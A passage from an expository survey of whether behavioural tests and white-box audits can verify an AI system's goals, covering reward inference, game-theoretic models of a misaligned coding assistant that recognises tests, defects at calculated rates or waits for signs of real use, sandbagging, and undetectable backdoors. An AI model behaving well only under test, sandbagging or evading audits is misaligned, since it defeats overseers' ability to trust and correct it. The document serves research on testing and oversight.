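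Real examiners cannot build any environment they like, so Amin and Singh also tested mazes of 100 squares in which they could change only the walls. One square was worth 10 points, five were worth 1, and the rest were worth nothing. The best of 1,300 ways of inferring the rewards from a single maze still got at least one square wrong by more than 5 points on average. When the experimenter can choose only from a fixed set of mazes, always picking the one expected to give the most new information takes only slightly more experiments than the best possible strategy. A follow-up paper, *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), also uses several tasks, in order to generalise to new ones.

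For the partly random system that Cao and colleagues study, knowing its policy in two environments can be enough to determine its reward function up to a constant. The environments must differ enough in what the actions lead to or in how heavily the system discounts the future. If they differ only a little, small errors in measuring the policy can cause large errors in the inferred reward function.

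These results assume that the system has the same reward function in every environment and pursues it competently. Amin and Singh also exclude an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes, which can imitate any goal through any number of experiments. The results further assume that the agent doesn't choose its actions to influence whoever is watching. In the running example, an examiner who sometimes swapped the strict reviewer for a careless one would soon catch an assistant that wanted only approval, unless the assistant guessed that the swap was a test.

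### A driving test for values

An examiner checking whether a system's goal is acceptable doesn't have to find out exactly what the goal is. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, compare the task to a driving test, a short set of questions that can be put to any robot. They define a robot as aligned if its policy earns as much as any policy could under the human's reward function, from every starting situation. An approximate version allows a shortfall of at most ε. Although the paper calls this value alignment, it is a behaviour claim, because it concerns what the robot does and not what it values.

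The clearest example is a robot on an island. The human's reward function gives 50 points for reaching a green goal, −1 for each white square and −50 for each blue square, which is water. Two questions are enough to verify any robot that meets the assumptions: would it rather finish at the goal than visit more white squares, and would it rather cross white squares than blue ones? Three numbers determine everything the robot does, so each answer restricts its behavior everywhere on the island. As with the threshold systems, and unlike the combination lock, one answer rules out many candidates.

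The guarantee depends on several strong assumptions:

- The robot is rational, meaning that it always takes an action that is best according to some reward function of its own.
- That reward function is a weighted sum of features, such as the colours of the squares, and the human knows all of them and uses the same ones.
- The human knows their own reward function.
- The human can ask about more than actions. They may ask for the robot's weights, the reward it gives to particular states, the total reward it expects from them, or which of two whole routes it prefers.
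- The answers are true.

If the examiner can only ask what the robot would do in a given state, exact verification is impossible, because a robot that is indifferent between two actions may give the right answer during the test and later take the other action. Brown and colleagues tried several ways of choosing such questions on grids like the island. The most accurate was nearly perfect, but none guaranteed a correct result.

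The assumption about shared features would worry the company most. Suppose the examiner's list covers security, speed and cost but leaves out the reviewer's approval. The assistant that wants approval could then answer every question about reviewed work correctly, and its perfect score would be no evidence of how it behaves when its work isn't reviewed. Brown and colleagues reply that the features can be as complex as we like, that a neural network can learn them, and that a robot may be able to notice when it can't explain a person's requests with the features it has. They also found that a test can be useful when the human can't write down a reward function. In a driving simulator, they inferred the reward function from a person's preferences between routes and used it to generate the test. The best tests based on simulated preferences were completely accurate, and one had only six questions.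 A pilot test based on real people's preferences was 72% accurate.

Finally, they prove that two questions can verify approximate alignment across infinitely many environments that share the same states and the same human reward function. Each question is a whole environment, which the examiner can design without restriction, and the examiner sees what the robot would do in every state. With 1,000 states, the two questions can therefore provide up to 2,000 answers. Still, the number of environments needed doesn't grow with the number of states, whereas it does when an examiner wants to recover the reward function itself.

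### When the goal is known but the beliefs are not

Even an examiner who knew the system's goal might not be able to predict its behaviour, because behaviour also depends on beliefs. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) studies an AI system that acts on a world model, an internal account of what causes what. The system makes whichever decision it expects to produce the most utility, the paper's word for reward. It is also "grounded", meaning that its beliefs about the effects of its decisions are correct in the environment where it was trained. The examiner sees the circumstances, the decisions and the resulting utility, and wants to rule out in advance at least one decision the system could make after something changes.

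In the paper's example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B. In the training data, 40% of patients have good blood pressure. All of these patients recover with treatment A (40% of the total), and half recover with treatment B (20% of the total). The system then has to treat patients who all take a second drug that gives them good blood pressure. Which treatment will it rate as better?

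The system knows how the original 40% respond. The remaining 60% may differ in other ways, such as fitness, and the data don't show how they would respond if a drug improved their blood pressure. The system might believe that all of them would recover, or that none would. It could therefore expect a recovery rate anywhere from 40% to 100% with treatment A, and from 20% to 80% with treatment B. It may think A is better by as much as 80 percentage points or worse by as much as 40, so the examiner can't rule out either treatment.

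Bellot and colleagues prove a general condition. In its simplest form, the examiner can rule out treatment B if

P<sub>A</sub>(z and recovery) > P<sub>B</sub>(z and recovery) + 1 − P<sub>B</sub>(z),

where z is the condition that the change imposes on everyone, and each probability comes from the training data for that treatment. The left side is the worst that the system could expect from A, and the right side is the best that it could expect from B. If 90% of patients had started with good blood pressure, and A cured all of them while B cured half, the worst case for A would be 90% and the best case for B would be 55%. The examiner could then be certain that the system would not choose B. If no treatment meets the condition, there are always two world models that fit all the data and lead to different choices, so no cleverer analysis of the same data could help.

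The examiner can therefore say more about a new environment if the condition it imposes was already common. For the coding assistant, the change might be removing the reviewer. If reviewers happened to be absent in only 1% of the training data, the examiner could never rule out quick work from that data alone. An examiner who removed the reviewer for randomly chosen requests would see directly what unreviewed work leads to and what the assistant does about it. Bellot and colleagues show that observing a system grounded in several environments tightens the limits.

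The limits are looser if the goal is uncertain too. Suppose the medical AI has its own idea of recovery, and we know only that it counts at least 90% of patients who have really recovered as recovered. The system may then think A is up to 64 points worse, rather than 40. If we know nothing about how its idea of recovery relates to ours, we can't rule anything out. The same is true if the system learns that something has changed but not how.

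### Does the examiner need the true goal?

An examiner can certify an assistant without finding the one true reward function. Skalse and colleagues point out that ambiguity does no harm if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended use. The company can accept an even weaker condition, that every goal the examiner hasn't ruled out would lead to good enough behaviour in the situations the assistant will meet. An assistant that avoids flaws could pass whether it does so to protect customers or because it likes tidy code, but one that wants approval could not pass if someone might approve its work without reading it.

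To apply this condition, the examiner still has to know what situations will arise, which was also the difficulty with the behaviour claim. Cao and colleagues cite the economist Robert Lucas to explain why economists care about the actual rewards. Lucas argued that a model that only reproduces people's past behaviour may fail when a new policy changes their circumstances. For the same reason, a goal is useful to an examiner only if it predicts behaviour under conditions other than those in which the examiner inferred it, even if it doesn't describe what goes on inside the system. Researchers have begun to test whether goals inferred for language models can do this.

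### Reward functions fitted to language models

Two papers try to manage the ambiguity. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) infers a probability distribution over reward functions instead of picking one. The width of that distribution shows how much uncertainty the data leave. *Learning from Failures* (2025) narrows the range of possible reward functions by focusing on pairs of answers that the fitted reward function ranks wrongly or with little confidence.

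*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) uses the mathematical fact that a language model that has to state its choice with a single token follows exactly the same rule as a standard economic model of choice, in which people pick options with higher utility more often. The language model is therefore a partly random chooser like the one Cao and colleagues study, except that it makes only one choice and has no future steps to consider. The models' choices were coherent about economic content, but they also changed when the researchers relabelled or reordered identical investment portfolios. A reward function that gives extra points to whatever comes first would fit such choices. We call this a bias rather than a goal, but that is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

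There may also be no single reward function to find. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports that models' choices between pairs of options form cycles, such as choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A, that no single ranking can explain. A mixture of several consistent rankings often predicted new choices better than a single ranking did.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) had more success with a single ranking, but the ranking didn't predict how well models worked for the outcomes they preferred. The researchers asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another, and fitted a utility to each outcome. The utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting. The researchers then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, reports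 on technical failures and translations for a competition, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their entry won. If the utilities described something the models were trying to bring about, a model should have worked harder for an outcome it ranked highly. Judges who couldn't see the offers preferred the work done for highly ranked outcomes 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance.

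The models could have done better work, since simply urging them to make an effort produced the preferred entry 76.8% of the time. They also didn't ignore the offers entirely, because the promise of a clearly harmful outcome made their work worse. They may not have believed that anyone would pay for the outcomes they liked, and a goal could affect more than the quality of their writing. Still, someone who had seen only the 94.4% would probably have expected these utilities to affect the models' work.

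*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) addresses the problem of the unknown planner by assuming that a model can fall short only in certain ways. It may neglect the future, look only one step ahead, repeat its last action, or choose inconsistently or at random. None of these shortcomings turns a maximiser into a minimiser, so the assumption excludes that possibility. Abels and colleagues estimate a model's preferences and shortcomings together from its choices in three games about sharing money and protecting a common resource. They told the models what to care about, using 24 different profiles, so they knew roughly which preferences to expect. The inferred preferences broadly matched the instructions, with exceptions that varied by model and by game.

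Preferences measured with standard questionnaires and choice tasks did not consistently predict what the models did in the games, but preferences inferred from one game did help predict choices in the others. This suggests that an examiner who wants to predict how the coding assistant will treat the company's customers should infer its goals from programming work in which those customers have something at stake, rather than by asking it to rank outcomes.

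## What can tests show about a system that may be trying to pass them?

An examiner who estimates a failure rate or a goal from a system's behaviour assumes that the system would have behaved the same way if it were not being tested. This was not true of some Volkswagen diesel cars, whose software could detect an emissions test and switch the engine to a low-emissions mode until the test was over. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cite this multibillion-dollar scandal from 2015 in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* as a warning to anyone who tests AI systems in simulation.

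More tests of the same kind would not have helped. If an inspector had measured 10,000 of these cars in a laboratory and found them all clean, the rule of three would have put the rate of dirty engines below 3 in 10,000. That bound would have applied only to cars in a laboratory, because the laboratory conditions made the engines run clean.

*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) lists other cases. Some smartphones speed up when they detect a common benchmark. HP printers accepted other companies' ink cartridges during testing but began to reject them after a software update, and a delay of several months made the change harder to notice. People planned the deception in all these cases. The worry about AI is that a system might deceive its testers without anyone having planned it.

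In what game theory calls a pooling equilibrium, good and bad types act alike, so an observer can't tell which type they are facing, and nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour. Suppose a company will use any coding assistant that passes its tests. An assistant that prefers to insert flaws will write secure code until the tests are over, just as one that prefers secure code would. If the company thought before testing that there was a 50% chance the assistant preferred to insert flaws, it should still think so after a perfect result.

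Examiners can often threaten people with a penalty. In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) study audits of people who claim benefits or apply for loans. They assume that the penalty for a false report is at least as large as the payment, so nobody who expects an audit has a reason to lie. The company can't fine an assistant, and in the models of testing that follow, the worst it can do is not use the assistant.

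### A thousand tests and ten thousand tasks

Kovařík and colleagues analyze a simple model of a coding assistant. On each task, the assistant can comply by writing secure code or defect by inserting a flaw. Before testing, the company thinks there is a 50% chance the assistant is misaligned, meaning it prefers to defect in real use. The company gives it 1,000 tests and, if it sees no defection, uses it for 10,000 real tasks.

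First suppose that a misaligned assistant defects on a fixed 1% of tasks, whatever the circumstances. It would pass all 1,000 tests with probability 0.99<sup>1,000</sup>, or about 1 in 23,000. A clean result would therefore be very strong evidence that the assistant is aligned.

Now suppose the system can recognise every test. It complies on 1,000 tests, passes, and can then defect on 10,000 real tasks. Unlike the robot that misbehaves once it has passed, it doesn't need to learn the verdict, only to know that a task is real.

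The interesting case is an assistant that acts strategically but can't tell tests from real tasks. It has to choose one probability of defecting, p, and use it everywhere. Suppose that each defection in real use is worth 1 point to it, and that complying and not being in use at all are both worth nothing. Its average score is then

10,000 × p × (1 − p)<sup>1,000</sup>.

With a higher p, the assistant defects more often if it passes, but it is less likely to pass. If it defected on 1 task in 100, it would almost never pass, and its average score would be about 0.004. If it defected on 1 in 10,000, it would pass 90% of the time but then defect only once on average, for an average score of 0.9. The average score is highest when 1 − p = 1,000p, or p = 1/1,001. The assistant then passes 37% of the time and, when it does, defects about 10 times in 10,000 tasks, for an average score of 3.7.

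The tests catch this assistant 63% of the time. When they miss it, it defects only about 10 times, because defecting more often would have raised the risk of being caught. A clean result lowers the probability that the assistant is misaligned from 50% to about 27%. If the company ran 10,000 tests instead of 1,000, the assistant would defect on 1 task in 10,001. It would still pass 37% of the time, but would then defect only about once. In this case, more testing reduces the harm without making the company more likely to detect the misalignment.

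### A small change in what the system prefers

These numbers depend heavily on the assumption that complying is worth nothing. Let c be the value of a compliant real task, where a defection is still worth 1 and not being in use is worth 0. The best probability of defecting is now

p = 1 − (1,000/1,001) × 1/(1 − c),

or zero if the formula gives a negative number.

| Value of a compliant task (c) | Defects on | Chance of passing | Average defections if it passes |
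|---|---|---|---|
| −0.01 | 1 task in 92 | 1 in 57,000 | 109 |
| 0 | 1 task in 1,001 | 37% | 10 |
| 0.0005 | 1 task in 2,003 | 61% | 5 |
| 0.001 | no tasks | 100% | 0 |

The assistant never defects once c reaches 1/1,001. An assistant that always complies could instead defect with a tiny probability p. It would then gain p × (1 − c) on average from each real task. But the 1,000 tests would expose it with probability about 1,000p, and it would then lose the c points it was getting from each task. Defecting is worthwhile only if 1 − c is greater than 1,000c, which means that c is less than 1/1,001.

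This supports the behaviour claim. An assistant that gets even a thousandth as much from ordinary work as from a defection has too much to lose by defecting, so it will write secure code on every task. The goal claim is still false, but the examiner cannot discover this because the transcript is the same as an aligned assistant's. The good behaviour also lasts only while the assistant is unsure whether it is being tested, and it would defect if it ever became certain that a task was real.

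An assistant that slightly dislikes complying, as in the top row, would almost certainly fail. The preferences in the table span only about a hundredth of the value of one defection. The examiner would have to know where the assistant lies in this range to predict what the tests will achieve.

The model leaves out much of what happens in practice. For example, the company never withdraws the assistant after finding a flaw in real use, though the risk of withdrawal would presumably make defecting less attractive. Kovařík and colleagues warn against taking the results too literally. Even many tests may not make the harm from a misaligned system as small as we like, since a real system may sometimes be sure that it is in use, or find a way to do harm that nobody notices.

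They model unnoticed harm by adding another option, "pretend", in which the assistant does whatever best serves its aims without any risk of detection, such as putting a weakness in encryption code that no reviewer would spot. If a misaligned assistant gains more from pretending than from complying, it will never comply. It will pretend or defect, and the tests can only affect how often it does each.

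### Clues about what is real

Real systems are likely to recognise some tests but not all. Kovařík and colleagues consider clues that are rare but unmistakable. On most tasks the assistant sees nothing that indicates whether it is being tested, but occasionally it sees something that could appear only in a test, or only in real use.

Suppose that 1% of real tasks contain such a clue, perhaps a live connection to the bank, and that no test ever does. The assistant can comply whenever the clue is absent, so that it passes every test and defects only on the 100 or so real tasks where it sees the clue. Running a million tests instead of 1,000 would give the company the same result, because none of them would contain the clue.

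Waiting for the clue can be the best strategy even if the clue is rare. Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, derive the best strategy for clues of this kind. With 1,000 tests and an assistant that gains nothing from complying, their formula implies that waiting is best if the clue appears in at least 1 in 1,001 real tasks. With more tests, waiting is worthwhile for even rarer clues, because defecting without the clue is more likely to end the assistant's chances.

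Clues that appear only in tests have a different effect. Suppose each test has a 99.9% chance of containing an obvious sign that it is a test, and real tasks never contain one. The assistant complies when it sees the sign. When the sign is missing, the task is probably real, so the assistant defects almost every time. On average, only one of the 1,000 tests lacks the sign, and the assistant passes 37% of the time, as before. If it passes, it then defects on nearly all 10,000 real tasks instead of about 10. The company may believe it has run 1,000 tests, but it has learned nothing from those with the sign.

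Here at least, more tests can help, because some will lack the sign. The company could also remove the sign from its existing tests, which would be cheaper.

### Making the system forget

Unlike most people who sit an exam, an AI system may not remember a test afterwards, because a company can run many identical copies of it or return it to the same starting state before each task. In game theory, an agent that forgets something it once knew has imperfect recall. If it can't even tell whether it has been in the same situation before, it is "absentminded".

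Chen and colleagues study how an examiner could use this. Their misaligned system is more hostile than the one above, because it would rather not be in use than behave well. Suppose it loses 1 point for each good action in real use and gains 4 for each bad one. If it behaved well 80% of the time, its gains and losses would cancel out. Behaving well more often would leave it worse off than not being in use, so it will never choose to do so.

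If the company rejects any system that misbehaves in a test, and a misaligned system can't tell tests from real use, the system's best plan against ten tests is to behave well 73% of the time. This gives it about a 4% chance of passing all ten. Against twenty tests, its best plan is to behave well 76% of the time, and its chance of passing them all falls to 0.4%. More tests make it behave slightly better, but it never behaves well more than 80% of the time, so with enough tests the company rejects practically every misaligned system. Chen and colleagues call this the screening effect.

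Testing can also have a disciplining effect, since a misaligned system that passes behaves better than it would if it knew its work was real. A company that could tolerate some bad work might prefer to rely on this effect by promising to use any system that behaves well in at least, say, 79% of a very large number of tests. A misaligned system would then behave well just over 79% of the time, and the company would profit from both aligned and misaligned systems. This might suit a company that wants rough drafts for a person to correct, but not one worried about a single hijackable query.

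Screening works even if the company can't bind itself to a rule in advance, because it doesn't want to use a system it has caught. Disciplining is less reliable without such a rule. If the company would profit from a misaligned system that behaves well 79% of the time, it will be tempted to use that system whatever the tests show, and a system that expects this has no reason to behave well. Chen and colleagues prove that without a binding rule, the company can do no better than it would by using only aligned systems.

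A system that remembers everything can still be unsure whether a task is real, provided the company varies the number of tests. For example, the company could pick a number from 0 to 99 at random, run that many tests, and then start real use without announcing it. A hostile system's best response is to misbehave on the first task, and 99% of the time that task is a test. But in the other 1% of cases, the company has to start using a system it hasn't tested at all.

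A company that seriously doubted the system would be foolish to keep this promise, and the same problem arises with any random number of tests up to a fixed maximum. After the maximum number of tests, a misaligned system can infer that the next task is real and will misbehave. The company knows this, and it can't take reassurance from the clean record because a misaligned system would have one too. It will therefore refuse to use the system unless it would have been willing to do so without testing. Real use would then have to begin at least one task earlier, where the same argument applies, and so on back to the first task. Chen and colleagues conclude that testing is useless against such a system unless the system has imperfect recall or the company can make a binding promise.

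Forgetting also helps when the system has clues, provided that they aren't conclusive. Chen and colleagues prove that, with enough tests, the company can still screen almost perfectly if every clue the system might see in real use also appears in tests with at least some minimum probability. The system must misbehave after some clue, because otherwise it would gain nothing from being in use, and that clue will eventually appear in a test. But this may take many tests. In one version of their model, the number needed before the results hold grows in proportion to τ/(1 − τ), where τ is the probability that the system's clue correctly identifies a test. Raising τ from 90% to 99.9% multiplies that number by 111.

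If live connections to the bank appear only in real use, the company can add convincing fakes to some of the tests, so that the system can't treat a connection as proof of real use. The company can do this only for clues it knows about and can fake.

All this assumes that the system finds its best strategy. Tewolde and colleagues note that finding it is computationally hard for absentminded agents in general, and in their experiments a leading commercial solver solved only tiny problems. In the simple models above, though, the best strategy is a one-line formula. Chen and colleagues also leave out what happens after a failure. A system that expected its developer to replace it with one with similar aims would have less reason to behave well.

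### Skills that a system can't fake

Pooling is possible only if the bad type can imitate the good one. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) ask what an examiner can do when some kinds of imitation are impossible. For example, a system that can't write a secure payment program can't pretend to have that skill, although a system that has it can pretend not to, which researchers call sandbagging.

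Suppose the company tests an assistant's skill before deciding how much freedom to give it. What the company can achieve depends on whether more capable assistants are better or worse aligned. If they are better aligned, the company can do as well as if it knew exactly which kind of assistant it had, because a badly aligned assistant lacks the skill to pass for a well-aligned one. If they are worse aligned, the most dangerous assistants can imitate the harmless ones by failing on purpose. Bergemann and colleagues show that questioning the assistant is then useless, and the company should give every assistant the same permissions.

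We can only learn which of these is true of real systems by studying them. A test of skill alone isn't enough, because in the bad case the capable assistants would hide their skill.

### Limiting what an untrusted system can affect

An examiner who can't find out a system's aims can still limit the damage it does. In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) study a medical AI that may be trying to help or to do harm. The designer can't test which it is trying to do, but can choose what information the AI receives.

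Suppose a treatment works for 40% of patients. Treating someone it helps is worth 1, treating someone it doesn't help is worth -1, and not treating is worth 0. Without more information, it is best to treat nobody. The designer now gives the AI a fact that divides patients into groups of 40% and 60%, and asks how many people in each group need treatment.

In the best case, the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need treatment, and the AI reports this. The designer treats them and gains 0.4 per patient on average. In the worst case, the facts are the same but the AI reports that two-thirds of the larger group need treatment and nobody in the smaller group does. This agrees with the known total, because two-thirds of 60% is 40%, so the designer can't detect the lie. The designer treats the larger group, none of whom benefit, and loses 0.6.

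The designer can reduce this risk by providing a fact that singles out only a few patients. Suppose that 25% of patients need treatment and the fact separates 1% of all patients from the other 99%. The AI can't persuade the designer to treat the larger group, because at most about a quarter of that group could need treatment. At worst, it can cause the designer to treat the 1% by mistake. But it can also help much less, since it can identify at most 1% of patients for treatment.

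The protection is weaker if half of all patients need treatment. A small lie about the 1% can then change the decision for the other 99%, because the designer was already undecided about them.

Fudenberg and Liang describe their approach as complementary to that of Chen and colleagues. For the payment software, the equivalent would be letting the assistant change only a small part of the code. The company would get less work from it, but could limit the harm without knowing anything about its values.

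### Two policies and one transcript

Santos-Grueiro turns the problem of test-dependent behaviour into a theorem about what behaviour can identify. It has three assumptions:

- The examiner sees the system's behaviour in only a finite set of situations.
- The system's policy may depend on a signal that is correlated with being in a test.
- There are two possible sets of values, one of which may be misaligned, whose policies agree in every tested situation but differ in others.

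No test limited to those situations can determine which of the two policies the system has. To prove this, Santos-Grueiro writes the probability of a transcript as the product of the probabilities of the examiner's questions and the system's answers. These probabilities are the same for both policies, so every transcript is equally likely under either.

The theorem is correct, but its third assumption already contains most of the conclusion. It repeats the million-input argument and, like Agarwal's version, assumes that an indistinguishable pair exists. The proof doesn't use the second assumption, and would be equally valid for two systems that had not detected they were being tested. The theorem also concerns identifying a system's exact values, which an examiner doesn't need to do to certify it.

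Santos-Grueiro presents the result as conditional, not as a universal impossibility. Applying it requires showing that such pairs of aligned and misaligned systems really occur. The game-theoretic models give a reason to expect them, since a misaligned system that recognises tests gains by behaving like an aligned one in exactly the situations the examiner looks at.

A simulation in the same paper shows how this can happen. An agent has to cross a grid without falling into lava. The lava always has guardrails beside it in the tests, but only half the time in real use. One agent always avoids the lava. Another takes a risky shortcut whenever there are few guardrails. In 100,000 test runs, they failed 0.009% and 0.008% of the time, so the tests couldn't separate them. In real use, the careful agent failed 0.024% of the time and the other 48.4%. An examiner who had removed the guardrails from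 a few dozen tests would have found the difference.

Santos-Grueiro also trained a real language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct (about three billion parameters), to follow a pair of policies. Text before each request indicated either a test or real use. For the same requests, the model learned to output the label "REFUSE" when the text indicated a test and "COMPLY" when it indicated real use. Both labels were harmless. After about 1,500 training examples, the model gave the intended label every time on requests it had not seen before.

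Then Santos-Grueiro reworded the introductory texts while keeping their meaning. The model gave the intended label in only 459 of 2,880 cases, or 15.9%:

| Reworded text indicated | REFUSE | COMPLY | Neither label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A test | 458 | 0 | 982 |
| Real use | 501 | 1 | 938 |

The experiment shows that it is easy to train a model to switch its behaviour in response to a signal. This weakens the hope that training will rule out such policies because they are complicated. The experiment doesn't show that the model understood what a test was. After the rewording, the model refused about as often in "real use" as in "tests", so it seems to have learned particular words rather than the difference between the two situations. That would make it closer to the combination lock than to a system that works out for itself when someone is watching. An examiner who used the original "real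 use" text would have found the other behaviour immediately, and one who used only reworded texts would have seen it once in 2,880 tries.

The same paper has a more useful result about clues, because it sets a limit that an examiner could try to lower. The probability of any action can differ between tests and real use by at most √(2I), where I measures how much information the clues carry about whether the system is being tested. With no clues, I is zero and the probability can't differ at all. If a clue is right 55% of the time, both in tests and in real use, I is about 0.005 and the probability can differ by at most 10 percentage points.

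Even a small difference between a system's behavior in tests and in real use can matter when there are many tasks. If an unmistakable sign of real use appears in 1% of real tasks, a system that defects only when it sees that sign can pass every test and still defect 100 times in 10,000 real tasks, a difference of only one percentage point. Current language models already distinguish tests from real use better than chance, according to research that Santos-Grueiro cites.

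In *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) tries to reduce the clues about testing that reach a model's decisions, by training the model so that a simple detector can no longer identify a test from the model's internal activity. Santos-Grueiro tried this on two open models with three planted faults: agreeing with a user's false scientific beliefs, writing insecure code in response to a trigger, and revealing memorised private data. The training reduced the faults without measurably harming the models' other work. But the insecure code sometimes went away while the detector could still detect the clue, and in some runs a fault disappeared and then came back as the training pressure increased. Even when the detector fails, a better one might still find the information. Santos-Grueiro concludes that the method makes test-dependent behaviour harder but can't guarantee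 that it is absent.

### Does the system need to have goals?

The game-theoretic models describe a system that weighs the value of defecting next month against the risk of exposure today. This seems to require stable goals and considerable foresight, and it isn't clear that current language models have either. They can choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, and they didn't write better essays when offered funding for outcomes they preferred.

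Bergemann and colleagues reply that an AI's "preferences" can be shorthand for coherent behaviour. If a system's choices are consistent enough, we can describe it as if it were maximising something, whatever goes on inside. They expect commercial pressure to make future systems more coherent. Their reply answers the worry about whether machines really want things, but it doesn't help if the choices are inconsistent.

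Kovařík and colleagues give a stronger reply, that selection can produce the same pattern without any goals or foresight. Some weeds have come to look like the crops they grow among because farmers pull up the ones that look different. In another example, researchers evolved simple digital organisms and tried to prevent them from reproducing too fast by checking how fast they reproduced in test episodes. The organisms evolved to reproduce fast everywhere except in those episodes.

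If a developer discards every version of an AI model that misbehaves in tests, the share of deceptive versions among those left could rise. For example, of 1,000 versions, 900 might misbehave everywhere, 99 might behave well everywhere, and one might misbehave only outside the tests. Testing removes the 900 and leaves 100, including the deceptive one. The developer is much better off, but the share of deceptive versions has risen from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, and more tests of the same kind would not lower it.

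Besides being selected against misbehaving in tests, the organisms gained an advantage from reproducing fast outside them, so there was constant pressure towards fast reproduction. A coding assistant might face similar pressure if its training rewards finishing tasks quickly, cutting corners saves time, and only the tests penalise it. Without some such reward, selection would not particularly favour a version that behaves well in tests and badly elsewhere over one that behaves well everywhere.

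The reply therefore supports the models' general warning better than their exact numbers. Selection can produce a system that passes every test and misbehaves afterwards, but nothing suggests that it would produce one that defects once in 1,001 tasks. A system shaped by selection should also be easier to catch than one that reasons about its situation, because it responds only to clues that were present during selection, whereas a reasoning system could recognise a kind of test it has never seen. If the examiner changes those clues, as Santos-Grueiro did by rewording the introductory texts, the selected system's behaviour may well change too.

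## How much does access to a system's internals help?

An assistant that behaves well only during tests can produce the same transcript as one that always behaves well, but their internals must differ. In the million-input argument, something in the bad system's program made it treat one input differently, and an examiner with white-box access can look for it. This access removes the limit that came from missing information, because the weights and the code that runs them determine the assistant's response to every possible request.

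Even with access to the weights, working out what they imply may take too long, since even simple questions about neural networks can be NP-complete. The examiner also has to interpret what they find. A pattern of internal activity that appears whenever the bank's name does could trigger flawed code, or it could just be how the assistant represents a bank.

### The case for looking inside

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that examiners need white-box access even to systems whose customers will see only the outputs. One reason is that an examiner with the weights can calculate gradients, which show how a small change in the input would change the output. An examiner looking for a request that makes the assistant write a flaw can then guess less, because the gradients show which changes make a flaw more likely. This works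 best for images, because pixels, unlike words, can be changed slightly. Even so, several of the most effective attacks on the closed models GPT-4 and Claude 2 were first developed against an openly available model, whose weights the attackers could read.

The examiner can also disturb the assistant's internal activity directly, without searching for an input, until the assistant writes a flaw. This might expose a flaw with a trigger like the combination lock's, even if nobody finds the code. But the disturbance may not match the effect of any request a person could send, so the company might never see that flaw in use.

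Another technique is fine-tuning, or training the model a little further. Casper and colleagues cite work in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training. An examiner can also use fine-tuning to find abilities that a model still has but doesn't show.

They also recommend "outside-the-box" access, meaning access to training data, documentation and the developer's own test results. This would have helped with the assistant that wanted only approval, because an examiner who learned that a strict reviewer had checked every page during training would know to test the assistant without a reviewer.

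Developers worry that examiners will leak their models. Casper and colleagues reply that examiners can run their tools on the developer's servers without copying the weights, or work at the developer's offices, much as international inspectors visit nuclear plants. In January 2024, when they wrote, outside examiners of the leading closed models had little more than black-box access and some summary documents, as far as the public knew. Some examiners have since had deeper access.

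*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any audit needs at least black-box testing, because the results are sure to match how the system behaves in practice. The Volkswagen cars are a counterexample if "in practice" means on the road. The argument better supports not relying on inspection alone. A company uses a whole product, including filters and other software around the model, and an examiner who studied only the weights could miss a fault in how the parts work together.

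*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone can hide behaviour in a model so that no efficient test will find it and, for some kinds of model, no efficient inspection of the internals will either. An examiner therefore cannot promise to find everything a saboteur might have planted.

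### Checking one request at a time

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, don't ask the examiner to declare a whole model clean. Their examiner looks at a single request as it arrives and decides whether it is a trigger. They study this as a game about functions that answer yes or no:

1. An attacker chooses a clean function and a distribution of inputs.
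2. A random draw from that distribution picks the trigger.
3. The attacker builds an altered function, which gives a different answer on the trigger but disagrees with the clean function on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
4. The examiner receives either the clean function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to tell which.

The examiner can read the function's full description and see its answers on random inputs. The attacker must choose the clean function before learning the trigger. Otherwise the attacker could start with a lock that opens only for the trigger and swap it for one that opens only for some other code. Whichever lock the examiner was given, they would see an ordinary lock and an input that fails to open it.

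If computing time is unlimited, the examiner's chance of error is roughly proportional to ε times the VC dimension of the class of functions, up to the 50% of a pure guess. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible combination of answers. It is one for Agarwal's threshold systems, because no threshold system outputs 1 for the smaller of two numbers and 0 for the larger.

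Suppose the VC dimension is 10 and the altered function differs on at most one input in 10,000. The examiner collects the function's answers to about 2,000 random inputs. At least 80% of the time, the attacker changed none of these answers. From the sample, the examiner predicts how a normal function in the class would answer the suspicious input. If none were changed, this prediction is wrong at most about 0.5% of the time. The examiner repeats the process with fresh samples, takes a majority vote, and raises the alarm if the vote disagrees with the function's actual answer. With enough repetitions, the examiner is wrong at most about 1.5% of the time.

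Here, unlike in random testing, a rarer trigger is easier to catch. The examiner already has the suspicious input, and the fewer answers the attacker changed, the more reliably the examiner can infer from the remaining answers what the clean function would have done.

The guarantee has little direct use for large language models. A neural network's VC dimension grows at least about as fast as its number of weights, so with 100 billion weights the result covers only triggers that affect far less than one input in 100 billion. The prediction method also takes exponential time, though it becomes fast if functions in the class can be learned efficiently from examples. But Christiano and colleagues prove, under cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient examiner can do noticeably better than guessing when the class is all programs of reasonable size.

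They also found that looking inside makes the job very easy for decision trees. A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. Only about one random input in a million reaches any particular leaf 20 checks deep.

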